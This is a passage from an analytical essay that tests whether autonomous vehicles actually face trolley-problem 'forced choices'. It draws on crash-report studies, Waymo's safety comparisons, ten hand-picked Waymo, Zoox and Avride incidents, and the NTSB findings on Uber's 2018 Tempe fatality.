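| Conflict with a vehicle from the side at an intersection | 180 | 18.6% |
| Changing lanes or merging | 156 | 16.1% |
| Kerbside or parked vehicle | 116 | 12.0% |
| Vulnerable road user | 17 | 1.75% |
| Turning across another vehicle's path | 14 | 1.4% |
| Stopping or an obstruction at low speed | 9 | 0.9% |

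The other party was a vehicle in 901 reports (92.9%), a cyclist in 14 and a pedestrian in three. The typical reported crash is therefore very different from most of the philosophers' thought experiments, which involve pedestrians. The low share of pedestrian crashes does not prove that the cars are especially safe around pedestrians, because a company that reported every scratched bumper would have a low share even if its cars hit pedestrians as often as human drivers do.

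According to the reports, the other road user was at fault in 82.9% of crashes and the self-driving car in 14.0%. Alam and colleagues warn against taking these figures as proof of who caused the crashes, because the way companies describe a crash affects who appears to be at fault.

The researchers used ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 Thinking, to read the reports rather than reading them by hand. They uploaded each report with 25 questions and an instruction to answer "NA" if ChatGPT was less than 50% confident. A separate program then sorted the answers into types of crash by fixed rules.

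This worked much better for broad facts than for details. The program found inconsistent information about how the vehicles had been moving in 686 of the 970 reports (70.7%). It attributed 515 of these cases to contradictions within the report or errors in its own processing, and the other 171 to ambiguous situations. Alam and colleagues think the forms are partly responsible, because the checkboxes and the written account do not always match. But they did not check the results against a full set of reports coded by people, so it is unclear how many errors came from the companies and how many from the software.

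The contradictions hardly affect the finding that most crashes were with other vehicles, since that is easy to extract from a form. But they are a serious problem for anyone looking for forced choices, because whether a car could have gone elsewhere depends on exactly how it and nearby vehicles were moving.

### Checking the share of stopped cars

El-Yabroudi and colleagues built a dataset of 728 Californian crashes from 2014 to September 2024. For reports from 2019 onwards, they wrote a program that read the form's boxes directly, without using a language model to interpret them. For earlier years, they mostly used data other researchers had entered by hand. The car was stationary in 311 crashes (43%) and moving in 405, and 12 reports did not specify.

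In the 970 reports, Alam and colleagues' categories for stopped cars add up to 472 crashes, or 48.7%. Most of the 728 reports are probably among the 970, so the two studies are not independent evidence. But they use different methods, and their rough agreement suggests that the car was stopped in two-fifths to half of the crashes.

El-Yabroudi and colleagues also sorted the crashes by damage to the self-driving car. Only 14 involved major damage and 100 moderate damage. These figures are a poor guide to human harm, because a car that badly injured a cyclist might have only minor damage, such as a broken headlight.

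They gave three AI chatbots the accounts of the moderate and major crashes and asked whether the crashes could have been avoided. This comes close to asking whether harm was unavoidable, the first part of the test for a forced choice. But they asked about each group of crashes as a whole, and the chatbots did not judge each crash individually. The chatbots replied that better human driving would have prevented many of the crashes and that some were probably unavoidable.

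### Comparison with human drivers' crashes

A comparison with human drivers could show whether self-driving cars meet different kinds of emergency. *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* (Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues, 2026) compared 555 crashes of self-driving cars with 39,270 crashes of human-driven ones. The US Department of Transportation funded this University of Wisconsin–Madison study. The self-driving crashes came from Waymo's and Cruise's Californian and federal reports up to 2023, excluding duplicates and crashes in which a person was driving. The human-driven crashes came from a national sample of crash reports, limited to urban areas in the western United States.

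| Share of crashes | Self-driving cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 68.5% | 34.9% |
| Only one vehicle involved | 6.6% | 28.7% |
| One of the vehicles had stopped beforehand | 26.3% | 13.3% |
| Someone injured | 11.6% | 36.0% |
| Someone killed | 0% | 0.6% |

The difference in injuries comes partly from the reporting rules, since companies had to report scratches that human drivers would never mention to the police. Elsewhere, the study gives the injury figure for self-driving cars as 14.5%.

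Andriola and colleagues then turned each crash into a sequence of events, such as "car slows, other vehicle hits car". They measured how different two sequences were by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Adding or removing an event counted as one, and replacing one counted as two. A computer then grouped similar sequences, producing 13 groups for crashes involving automated vehicles and 16 for crashes involving human-driven ones.

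Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists formed groups of their own only in the human data. The automated data contained 18 such crashes, or 3.2%.

One group of about 22 crashes involving self-driving cars had no direct counterpart among the groups of human-driven crashes. Most commonly in this group, another vehicle moves into the lane ahead, the self-driving car slows down, and a third vehicle hits it from behind. This resembles Rafiee and colleagues' example in which braking for a child endangers a motorcyclist who is following too closely. The self-driving car may be hit from behind if it brakes hard, or hit the vehicle in front if it brakes gently.

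Of the patterns in the statistics, these 22 or so crashes look most like a choice between different people. But the sequences do not show how close the third vehicle was, whether the self-driving car took it into account, or whether gentler braking would have avoided both collisions. If it would have, the car was not forced to choose whom to harm.

None of the most common sequences in the 13 groups includes an emergency swerve by the self-driving car. This fits Davnall's advice to brake in a straight line, although a rare manoeuvre would not appear among the most common sequences.

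The human data cannot show how often people face forced choices either. The national sample has a field for what each driver did to avoid the crash, but in the most common sequence of each of the 16 human groups, that field is "unknown" for at least one driver.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Shares of crashes cannot show how often something happens per mile. The best source for per-mile rates is Waymo, which publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. Its cars covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that, compared with average human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (about 180 instead of 1,020).

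The reductions vary a good deal by type of injury crash:

| Injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle hits the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The Waymo figures come from its reports to NHTSA. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out motorways, and Waymo adjusts them to give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

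Waymo also raises the human rate of injury crashes to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. That is a national estimate and may not fit these five areas. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries do not use the correction.

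Waymo carried out the comparison itself, and its researchers led the peer-reviewed papers that set out the method. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations, but they would still rely on reports that Waymo wrote. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports complained that NHTSA's new order dropped some reporting and did not do enough about companies that under-report. El-Yabroudi and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Californian crashes that raised concerns about how much self-reporting varies. However, under-reporting would have to be enormous to explain a 95% reduction in serious crashes, which are also the hardest to hide.

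The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for drivers who are always attentive, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data do not count untouched vehicles as part of a crash. This makes the comparison fairer, but it could exclude crashes that involved a forced choice. If a Waymo car saved its passengers by swerving and two other vehicles collided as a result, the crash would be missing from these figures, though it should still be in the federal reports.

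### Who bears the cost of caution

Crash statistics are more useful for studying risk trade-offs than for studying forced choices. For example, Andriola and colleagues found that 88.9% of self-driving cars' right-turn crashes were rear-end collisions, while 60.7% of human drivers' right-turn crashes were angle collisions, in which one vehicle hits another that is crossing or joining its path. Left turns showed the same contrast, with 83.3% rear-end collisions for self-driving cars and 68.9% angle collisions for human drivers.

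A likely explanation is that the cars are more cautious. A car that waits for a larger gap is less likely to pull out in front of somebody, but the driver behind may expect it to go, start moving and run into it. Engineers decide how large a gap the car needs, so they influence how the risk is divided between the people in crossing traffic and the people behind. Himmelreich considers this kind of advance design decision more important than trolley cases.

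Trading side impacts for rear-end collisions looks like a good exchange, since a bump from behind at 5 mph is usually much less dangerous than a side impact at 35 mph. But the types of crash alone cannot show whether the people in the cars behind are worse off. If self-driving cars had far fewer angle collisions and the same number of rear-end ones, rear-end collisions would make up a larger share of crashes without becoming more common.

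Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers over the same number of miles. This may not mean that the people behind Waymo's cars benefited, because Waymo counts crashed vehicles, and a rear-end collision between two human drivers adds both the vehicle that hits and the one that gets hit. The human driver would therefore be the one in front in about 85 of the 169 expected cases. If nearly all of Waymo's 88 cases were collisions in which someone hit its car from behind, its cars were hit this way about as often as human drivers' cars would be.

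If that assumption is right, which cannot be confirmed from the published totals, Waymo's cars rarely run into others but are no better than average at avoiding being hit from behind. Their caution at junctions would have greatly reduced the danger to people in front and at the side, while leaving the danger to people behind roughly unchanged. That is much better than moving the risk from one group to another, though different settings might still reduce rear-end collisions.

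### How many forced choices the reports could be hiding

Crashes with a stopped car are the easiest to set aside. Such a car could in theory face a forced choice, as in Goodall's example of a car at a red light with a lorry approaching from behind and a cyclist alongside. But it would have to detect the danger, have somewhere to go and start moving within a second or two. Excluding the 472 Californian crashes with a stopped car leaves 498, many of them minor scrapes in which nobody faced serious harm.

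If somebody examined all 970 reports and found no forced choice, that would still not prove that the true share was zero. Suppose a share *p* of such crashes contains one. The chance of finding none in *n* reports is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, or approximately 3/*n*. For 970 reports, the limit is 0.31%, or about one crash in 320. Excluding the stopped cars raises it to 3/498, or 0.6% of the remaining crashes, which is still three crashes.

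This calculation assumes that someone has looked for forced choices in the crash reports and that the report form would reveal one. None of the three studies described here coded crashes for a choice between victims, so they do not provide the count of zero that the calculation requires.

The forms would also be poor evidence if someone did search them for forced choices. Alam and colleagues could not extract the self-driving car's speed from 75.6% of the reports or its lane from 76.5%. For the other vehicle, the speed was missing in 87.9% and the lane in 78.0%. The language model may have missed some of these details in the written accounts. But the form, as both Californian studies describe it, has no field for the paths that the software considered and rejected, or for people whom the car detected but did not hit. Those facts would distinguish a forced choice from a crash with no alternative.

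If a reader could recognise only a fraction *d* of the forced choices, finding none would give an upper limit of about 3/(970 × *d*):

| Forced choices that a reader could recognise | Upper limit if the reader found none |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.3% of crashes |
| One in four | 1.2% |
| One in twenty | 6.2% |
| None | No limit |

Roughly one in four reports gives the car's speed, but speed alone would not be enough. Even a complete form would not settle the question unless the company happened to mention a person in the other path. The real value of *d* may therefore be close to zero.

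Waymo's injury figures provide a weaker limit that does not depend on what the forms leave out. If a forced choice ended in a serious injury or death and something touched the Waymo car, it must be among Waymo's serious crashes. Waymo had about three of those crashes in 271.3 million miles. Even if all three were forced choices, that would be one every 90 million miles. Allowing for chance, the 95% upper limit for a count of three is about 7.8, or one every 35 million miles. If the world's 12 trillion annual miles of driving were like Waymo's, up to about 340,000 forced choices a year could end in serious injury or death.

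That limit is so high because it includes every serious crash as a possible forced choice. Lowering it would require examining the crashes one by one, which is practical because there are so few. Besides the three serious crashes, the most relevant are the 24 injury crashes involving a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

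## Single crash reports closest to a forced choice

Crash totals cannot show whether anyone was in the path a car could have taken instead, but the written account of a single crash sometimes can. The ten crashes below were hand-picked because they look more like a choice between victims than most crashes do. In three, a self-driving car braked or steered to avoid one party with others nearby. In four, a person or vehicle came at the car after another driver's crash or from the wrong side of the road. The last three involve animals. Because the crashes were hand-picked, they can show how a forced choice might come about, but not how often one does. According to NHTSA's *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (2026), there were 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system was on during the last 30 seconds before the crash. Nine of the ten crashes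 below happened after June 2025.

Most of the accounts come from the company that ran the car, which makes it hard to judge whether the car could have avoided the harm. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco said that a Zoox robotaxi had smashed his hand. According to SFist's *Man Claims Self-Driving Zoox Smashed His Hand* (2026), Zoox replied that he had suddenly opened the door of a parked vehicle and that "contact was unavoidable". The man's side says he was shutting the door. If so, the door had already been open for a while, and the robotaxi may have had time to go around it. An outsider would need the robotaxi's recordings to know who is right.

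### Steering away from another vehicle

One night in February 2026, a Waymo car was approaching a green light in Austin, Texas, at 32 mph in the second lane from the left. A driver queuing in the left-turn lane pulled out into the Waymo's lane. According to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-14096* (2026), the Waymo moved right to avoid the other car, which still hit its left side. Nobody reported an injury.

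The Waymo could also have braked in its lane. Braking hard would have endangered anyone close behind, rather than anyone in the lane to its right. Assuming the same idealised grip as earlier, a car at 32 mph can steer around something 11 m ahead but needs 15 m to stop. Waymo does not mention anyone behind or to the right. If the right-hand lane was empty, moving into it was just good driving. Nobody was hurt, so the crash fails the first part of the test anyway.

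The same manoeuvre injured a motorcyclist in 2018, when a car in Mountain View, California, moved towards the lane of a Waymo test vehicle. The test driver took control and swerved into the right lane, hitting the motorcyclist, who had just pulled out from behind to pass. The driver had not seen the motorcyclist, so he did not choose to hit one person rather than another. The crash does show that real traffic sometimes puts different people in a car's two possible paths, as philosophers imagine.

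Waymo said in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that its software had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle. In a simulation, the software slowed the Waymo vehicle and shifted it slightly within its lane, and nobody was hit. Waymo ran the simulation itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But the explanation is plausible, and it complicates the fourth part of the test, because a car that detects the people in both paths early enough can often avoid them all.

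A self-driving car can detect everyone around it and still crash if its software predicts their movements wrongly. In a 2025 crash in Las Vegas, a Zoox robotaxi predicted that a car approaching from the side would keep going, so it slowed and steered right. The other driver stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car. *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (Claims Journal, 2025) reported that nobody was injured and that Zoox recalled the software. If a pedestrian had been standing where the robotaxi was heading, an investigator might have wondered why it steered towards them, but the reason would have been the wrong prediction rather than a preference about whom to hit.

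Steering matters more at higher speeds. In February 2026, a Waymo car was travelling at 56 mph in the rightmost lane of a freeway in Scottsdale, Arizona. Ahead and to its left, one car hit another and pushed it across two lanes into the Waymo's path. The Waymo slowed and moved right, but the pushed car hit its left side and spun it round. According to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-13955* (2026), an ambulance took the driver of the pushed car to hospital with unknown injuries, and the Waymo's passenger alleged minor injuries.

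At 56 mph, a car with idealised grip needs 45 m to stop but can steer around something only 19 m ahead. But the Waymo was already in the rightmost lane, so steering right could only take it towards the edge of the road. Unless somebody was there, perhaps beside a broken-down car, braking and steering right put the same people at risk. The crash therefore seems to fail the third part of the test. The driver who went to hospital may also have been hurt in the first collision, before the Waymo was involved.

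The Waymo came to rest across two lanes, facing back towards the traffic. As it then tried to drive off the freeway, it touched an "Oversized Load" sign on a stopped lorry. Staying might have exposed its passenger to another collision, while moving might have endangered anyone who had got out of a vehicle. The software had much more time for this risk trade-off than for the crash itself.

### Braking with someone close behind

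The crash most like a philosopher's example happened in Las Vegas on 24 April 2024. A Zoox test vehicle with a safety driver on board braked for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who had been accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Rafiee and colleagues imagined almost the same crash, with a child in place of the cyclist, and acknowledged that their scenario was unlikely.

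This time we know who each action endangered. Braking endangered the motorcyclist, and carrying on might have endangered the cyclist. But Zoox wrote, in the chronology it gave NHTSA for a later recall, that its software had braked "unnecessarily hard". If that is right, gentler braking would probably have left both people unharmed, and the crash fails the first part of the test. It is also unclear whether the software took the motorcycle into account.

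Four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco ran into the back of another Zoox test vehicle. Zoox had taken interim measures the day after the first crash. Engineers decide in advance how to correct this kind of fault. They can make the car less quick to brake hard for a cyclist, which protects people behind it, but going too far puts cyclists at risk.

A car may also have to avoid several people at once. In June 2025, a Waymo car was entering a junction in San Francisco on a green light when four cyclists rode in from its right. The car slowed and moved into the left lane, and as it came to a stop, one cyclist touched its right rear corner. According to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-11044* (2025), the cyclist stayed upright and all four rode away. Steering clear of the first cyclist in a group can put the car in front of the last one. At a higher speed, this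 could have forced a choice between cyclists, but the car was moving at 1 mph.

### Crashes that came to the car

On the night of 7 August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man crossing the street outside a crosswalk and threw him into the left rear of a Waymo car coming the other way. He later died in hospital. The Waymo was empty and had slowed to try to avoid the collision, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, which relied on the Dallas police.

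Waymo also released figures on the crash, which Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. Its car was travelling at about 24 mph when it detected the man about 46 m ahead, on the far side of the road. It began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. The SUV was going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and threw the man about 9 m. By then the Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph.

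The Waymo could do very little once the SUV had hit the man. A vehicle at 35 mph covers 9 m in about 0.6 seconds, so the Waymo probably had no more than a second's warning. At 5 mph, a car moves forward about 2 m in a second and can hardly move sideways, however far it turns its wheels. The Waymo was also empty, so there was no passenger's safety to weigh against the man's. The crash meets the first part of the test, because serious harm was unavoidable by then, but it fails the second and third.

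The Waymo did have a choice earlier. It could have stopped from 24 mph in about 8 m, but it slowed gradually instead. If it slowed at a steady rate, it took about seven seconds to reach the man. At a constant 24 mph, it would have taken a little over four, so a car that had ignored him might have been well past him when the SUV hit him. But he could just as easily have walked into the Waymo's lane, so the bad outcome is poor evidence that slowing was a bad decision.

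Much less is known about a crash on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles on 26 July 2026. At about 5:44 in the morning, a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, crossed the double yellow lines and hit the front left of a Waymo carrying passengers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports, citing police, that a woman was critically injured and four other people were treated at the scene. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, summarises Waymo's slightly different report to NHTSA, in which one of the Waymo's riders also went to hospital with an alleged moderate injury and a second alleged a minor one.

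Neither account includes the Waymo's speed or whether it braked or steered. It could not have helped the pedestrian, because the other car had already hit her, but it might have been able to protect its riders by moving towards the kerb. That choice was very close to Nyholm and Smids's example of the oncoming truck only if someone was walking on the pavement, since otherwise there was nobody else to consider.

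In Miami Beach the same month, a Waymo had stopped for a car pulling out of a parking space. The driver of that car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist coming the other way. The collision threw the bicycle into the front of the stationary Waymo, and the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record reproduces Waymo's own account of the crash, but there is little in it to dispute. The Waymo could perhaps have reversed, but that would not have helped the cyclist, because only the bicycle hit the Waymo.

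The Miami Beach crash matters more for the statistics because it seems to meet the criteria for Waymo's count of serious crashes. The cyclist was seriously injured, and the bicycle touched the Waymo. The upper limit calculated earlier treated every crash in that count as a possible forced choice, and one crash like this would show how generous that assumption is.

Human drivers can also end up steering from one party towards another. In December 2024, an SUV driver in Los Angeles ran a red light and hit a car. According to the form Waymo (2024) filed with the California DMV, the SUV then swerved, narrowly missed a pedestrian, and hit a stationary Waymo and a pickup truck. Most people would probably approve of the swerve, because a vehicle body protects the people inside it. But the form doesn't show whether the driver meant to spare the pedestrian or had lost control.

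### A wrong-way driver

The real crash closest to the truck example happened in Los Angeles one night in September 2026. A Waymo was in the right-hand lane when an oncoming SUV, travelling fast, crossed three lanes of traffic towards it. The Waymo slowed, and the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it backwards into a streetlight at the kerb. The SUV's driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries, according to Waymo's account, reproduced in The Machine Record.

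Davnall's case for braking in a straight line does not cover crashes like this one. The alternative was to steer right, over the kerb. It is unclear whether the Waymo faced a forced choice, because its speed and the time it had to react are unknown. It may not have been able to move far enough before the impact. Waymo also does not mention whether anyone was on the pavement or in the car.

In a similar crash in California in July 2024, a Waymo did move. As it approached a stop sign, a car came towards it on the wrong side of the road. The Waymo slowed and moved towards the right side of its lane, but the other car hit its front corner, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024). The Waymo in the 2026 Los Angeles crash may have responded differently because it had less time or because its software was newer, so the difference does not show that the software was protecting someone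 on the pavement.

Lawlor's rule that a car should stay in its lane to protect bystanders might not have protected someone standing beside the streetlight. The Waymo apparently did not swerve, but the impact still pushed it to the kerb. To protect people on the pavement, a planner would have to predict where a collision would push the car as well as where the car would drive beforehand.

### Animals in the road

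When an animal is in the road, the danger to people often comes from braking for it. The software has to set how hard to brake before it can detect whether the driver behind will stop. This complicates what should be an easier choice, since almost everyone, including Germany's ethics commission, agrees that a person matters more than an animal.

In December 2025, a dog ran into the road from the right in front of a Waymo in Phoenix. The Waymo began to slow and move into the rightmost lane, probably to pass behind the dog, and a car following it hit it from behind. According to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-13372* (2025), the Waymo was traveling at 9 mph, and the Waymo's passenger went to hospital with minor injuries.

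The Waymo avoided a dog and its passenger was injured, but this does not show that the software preferred the dog to the passenger. Drivers are supposed to leave enough room to stop, and usually do, so when the Waymo began to slow, it probably looked as if nobody would be hurt. The first part of the test is therefore not met. Deciding how hard to brake is a risk trade-off, and a made-up example shows how it works.

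Suppose a car at 30 mph brakes for a dog, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes as hard as possible.

| | Car brakes at 7 m/s² | Car brakes at 3.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the car needs to stop | 13 m | 26 m |
| Gap the driver behind needs | 20 m | 8 m |

Braking gently protects a driver following 10 m behind, but the car will hit a dog 20 m ahead unless the dog moves. A self-driving car can measure the gap behind it, so engineers could program it to brake hard for a dog only when nobody is following closely, though it should brake hard for a child even when someone is.

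Two crashes in May 2025 show how braking for an animal can endanger other people. In Paradise Valley, Arizona, a Waymo braked for a cat, touched it and stopped. An SUV ran into the back of the Waymo, and another car then hit the SUV and a fourth vehicle that had stopped beside it. The cat ran off, and nobody reported an injury, although at least one airbag inflated, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-10695* (2025). Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-10837* (2025) describes a crash in Los Angeles in which a Waymo braked for a dog, and then its test driver braked too. The driver behind swerved left, clipped the Waymo and hit the dog, which left the scene.

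The best-known animal death, which did not involve hard braking, happened in San Francisco in October 2025. A Waymo was picking up passengers at the kerb when a cat sat down partly under its front right corner. A pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for the cat, which moved further under the car. The pedestrian stepped back, and the Waymo then pulled away and ran over the cat with a rear tyre. The form gives the car's speed as 5 mph. The cat, called Kitkat, was well known in the neighbourhood, and its death led to calls for tighter regulation, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

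The Waymo could have waited, which would have delayed its passengers by a few seconds and put nobody in danger, so this crash was not a dilemma. The important question is whether the software detected the cat. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-12070* (2025) describes the cat's movements in detail, but staff could have learned them from recordings afterwards. The software may never have detected the cat, or it may have lost track of it once it was under the car. A human driver might have missed the cat too, but would probably have wondered why somebody was crouching in front of the car.

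The facts are disputed in the case of a duck killed in Austin, reported in April 2026. A car run by Avride, a self-driving company based in the city, hit the duck near a park lake where she had a nest. A resident wrote that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" and had just gone through a stop sign, and that a person in the driver's seat had their hands off the wheel. Avride replied that its data showed the car had stopped at all the relevant stop signs (Landymore, 2026, *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*). It said it was investigating and would temporarily keep its cars off the roads around the lake.

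Avride's answer about the stop signs does not explain why the car hit the duck. The software may have failed to detect her, or detected her and treated her as too small to brake for. A witness could not tell the difference, but only the second would be a decision about whose safety matters. Engineers could investigate on a closed track by putting a duck-sized dummy in front of the car, with and without another vehicle close behind. If the car braked only when nobody was following, it would be trading the duck's safety against that of the people behind. If it never braked, the engineers would have to check its logs to see whether it had detected the dummy.

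### What the ten cases leave open

Eight of the ten crashes fail at least one part of the test, as far as the published accounts show. The other two are undecided.

| Crash | Why it was not a forced choice | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, February 2026 | Nobody was hurt | Who was behind the car or to its right |
| Scottsdale, February 2026 | Both paths seem to have endangered the same people | Whether anyone was at the edge of the road |
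| Las Vegas, April 2024 | Gentler braking would probably have harmed nobody | Whether the software had detected the motorcycle |
| Dallas, August 2026 | The car had no way to avoid the man and carried nobody | Whether an earlier stop would have helped |
| Miami Beach, July 2026 | The car was stationary | Little that matters |
| Phoenix, December 2025 | Harm to a person was avoidable | How hard the car braked and how close the driver behind was |
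| San Francisco, October 2025 | Waiting would have harmed nobody | Whether the software had detected the cat |
| Austin, reported April 2026 | No person was known to be in danger | Whether the software had detected the duck |
| Venice Boulevard, July 2026 | Undecided | The car's speed, what it did and who was near the kerb |
| Los Angeles, September 2026 | Undecided | Whether the car could reach the pavement in time and who was on it |

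In both undecided crashes, a human driver came into the Waymo's lane from the other side of the road. Goodall would expect this, and Himmelreich's argument from control leaves out this kind of danger. Waymo could probably settle both cases by publishing what its cars detected to their right in the last few seconds before impact and which paths the software evaluated.

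## Official investigations: what was decided before the crash

Waymo has not published what its cars detected in the two undecided crashes, but federal investigators can demand such records. During an inquiry into how Waymo's cars drive near school buses, NHTSA told the company to supply video of each incident, the paths its software had planned, and the movements it had predicted for people nearby (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

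The other federal investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that looks for the probable cause of a crash and does not assign blame. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists two completed investigations of crashes involving automated driving systems and two open ones as of April 2026. The NTSB investigated three of the four cases below, and other bodies investigated the fourth, in San Francisco. As far as the evidence shows, none of the four crashes required a choice between victims. People had largely settled the outcome earlier, through a setting, a default or a decision about where and how to run the cars.

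### Tempe: one second without braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car approached at about 44 mph and hit the woman at 39 mph.

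The car's log, which appears in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that it detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 m away. Braking at less than 2 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance, which is about as gentle as stopping for a red light. But the software kept changing its classification of her:

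| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None towards the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Driving along the next lane or staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
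| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. As late as 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was about 48 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding Uber's braking limits.

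At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer right, around what it had classified as a stationary object. The woman was walking to the right, so the car would have steered towards where she was going. The cause would have been a wrong prediction, as in Zoox's 2025 crash in Las Vegas. By 1.2 seconds, the plan no longer worked and the software registered an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required the car to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³. It had given the software two rules for emergencies:

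- *Wait one second.* The software held back from braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.
- *Brake hard only if that will prevent the collision.* If the hazard remained after the second and the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

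The second ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

When the emergency began, the car was about 22 m from the woman, too close to stop at 7 m/s² but far enough away to steer around her with idealised grip. If it had steered left, it might have passed behind her. NTSB does not mention anyone in the lane to the left, so there is no sign that the car had to choose between two people. Braking at that point would also have helped, though how much depends on how quickly the brakes could build up. If the woman had still been in the way, the approximate impact speeds would have been:

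| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Building up at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit at the time | 35 mph |
| Building up at 20 m/s³, Uber's limit after the crash | 23 mph |
| Full 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |

Under the old limit on how quickly braking could build up, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. Removing only the one-second wait would have changed little, because the software would have calculated that it could not prevent the collision and slowed gradually anyway. Removing only the ban on softening a collision would have left 0.2 seconds for braking. Uber would have had to change both rules and the build-up limit to reduce the impact speed much.

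The Volvo also had an automatic emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the emergency brake on. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed considerably before hitting it.

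### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told investigators that it had suppressed braking because of false alarms. Any system that detects hazards will sometimes brake when there is no hazard and sometimes fail to brake for a real one. For a given set of sensors and software, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

An unnecessary emergency stop endangers people in the car and behind it, as happened in Las Vegas when a Zoox test car braked hard and a motorcyclist ran into it. Missing a hazard endangers whoever is in front. Engineers therefore trade one risk against the other when they decide, ahead of the drive, how certain the software must be before it brakes.

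A hypothetical example shows why Uber's rule could have seemed reasonable. Suppose a fleet's software registers 1,000 emergencies, of which ten are real. If each unnecessary emergency stop has a 1 in 500 chance of seriously injuring someone, braking for all 990 false alarms would cause about two serious injuries. Waiting a second before braking might prevent nearly all of them. The wait would leave one person in serious danger if an attentive operator stepped in during nine of the ten real emergencies, but ten people if the operator was looking elsewhere.

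The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, along with Arizona's lax oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

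Uber had made the rule riskier by reducing the number of people watching. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras that could have shown whether operators were paying attention, but seldom checked the recordings. Uber's safety case for the one-second wait depended on the operator watching the road, but a person who supervises a machine that almost always works tends to stop watching it, which researchers call automation complacency.

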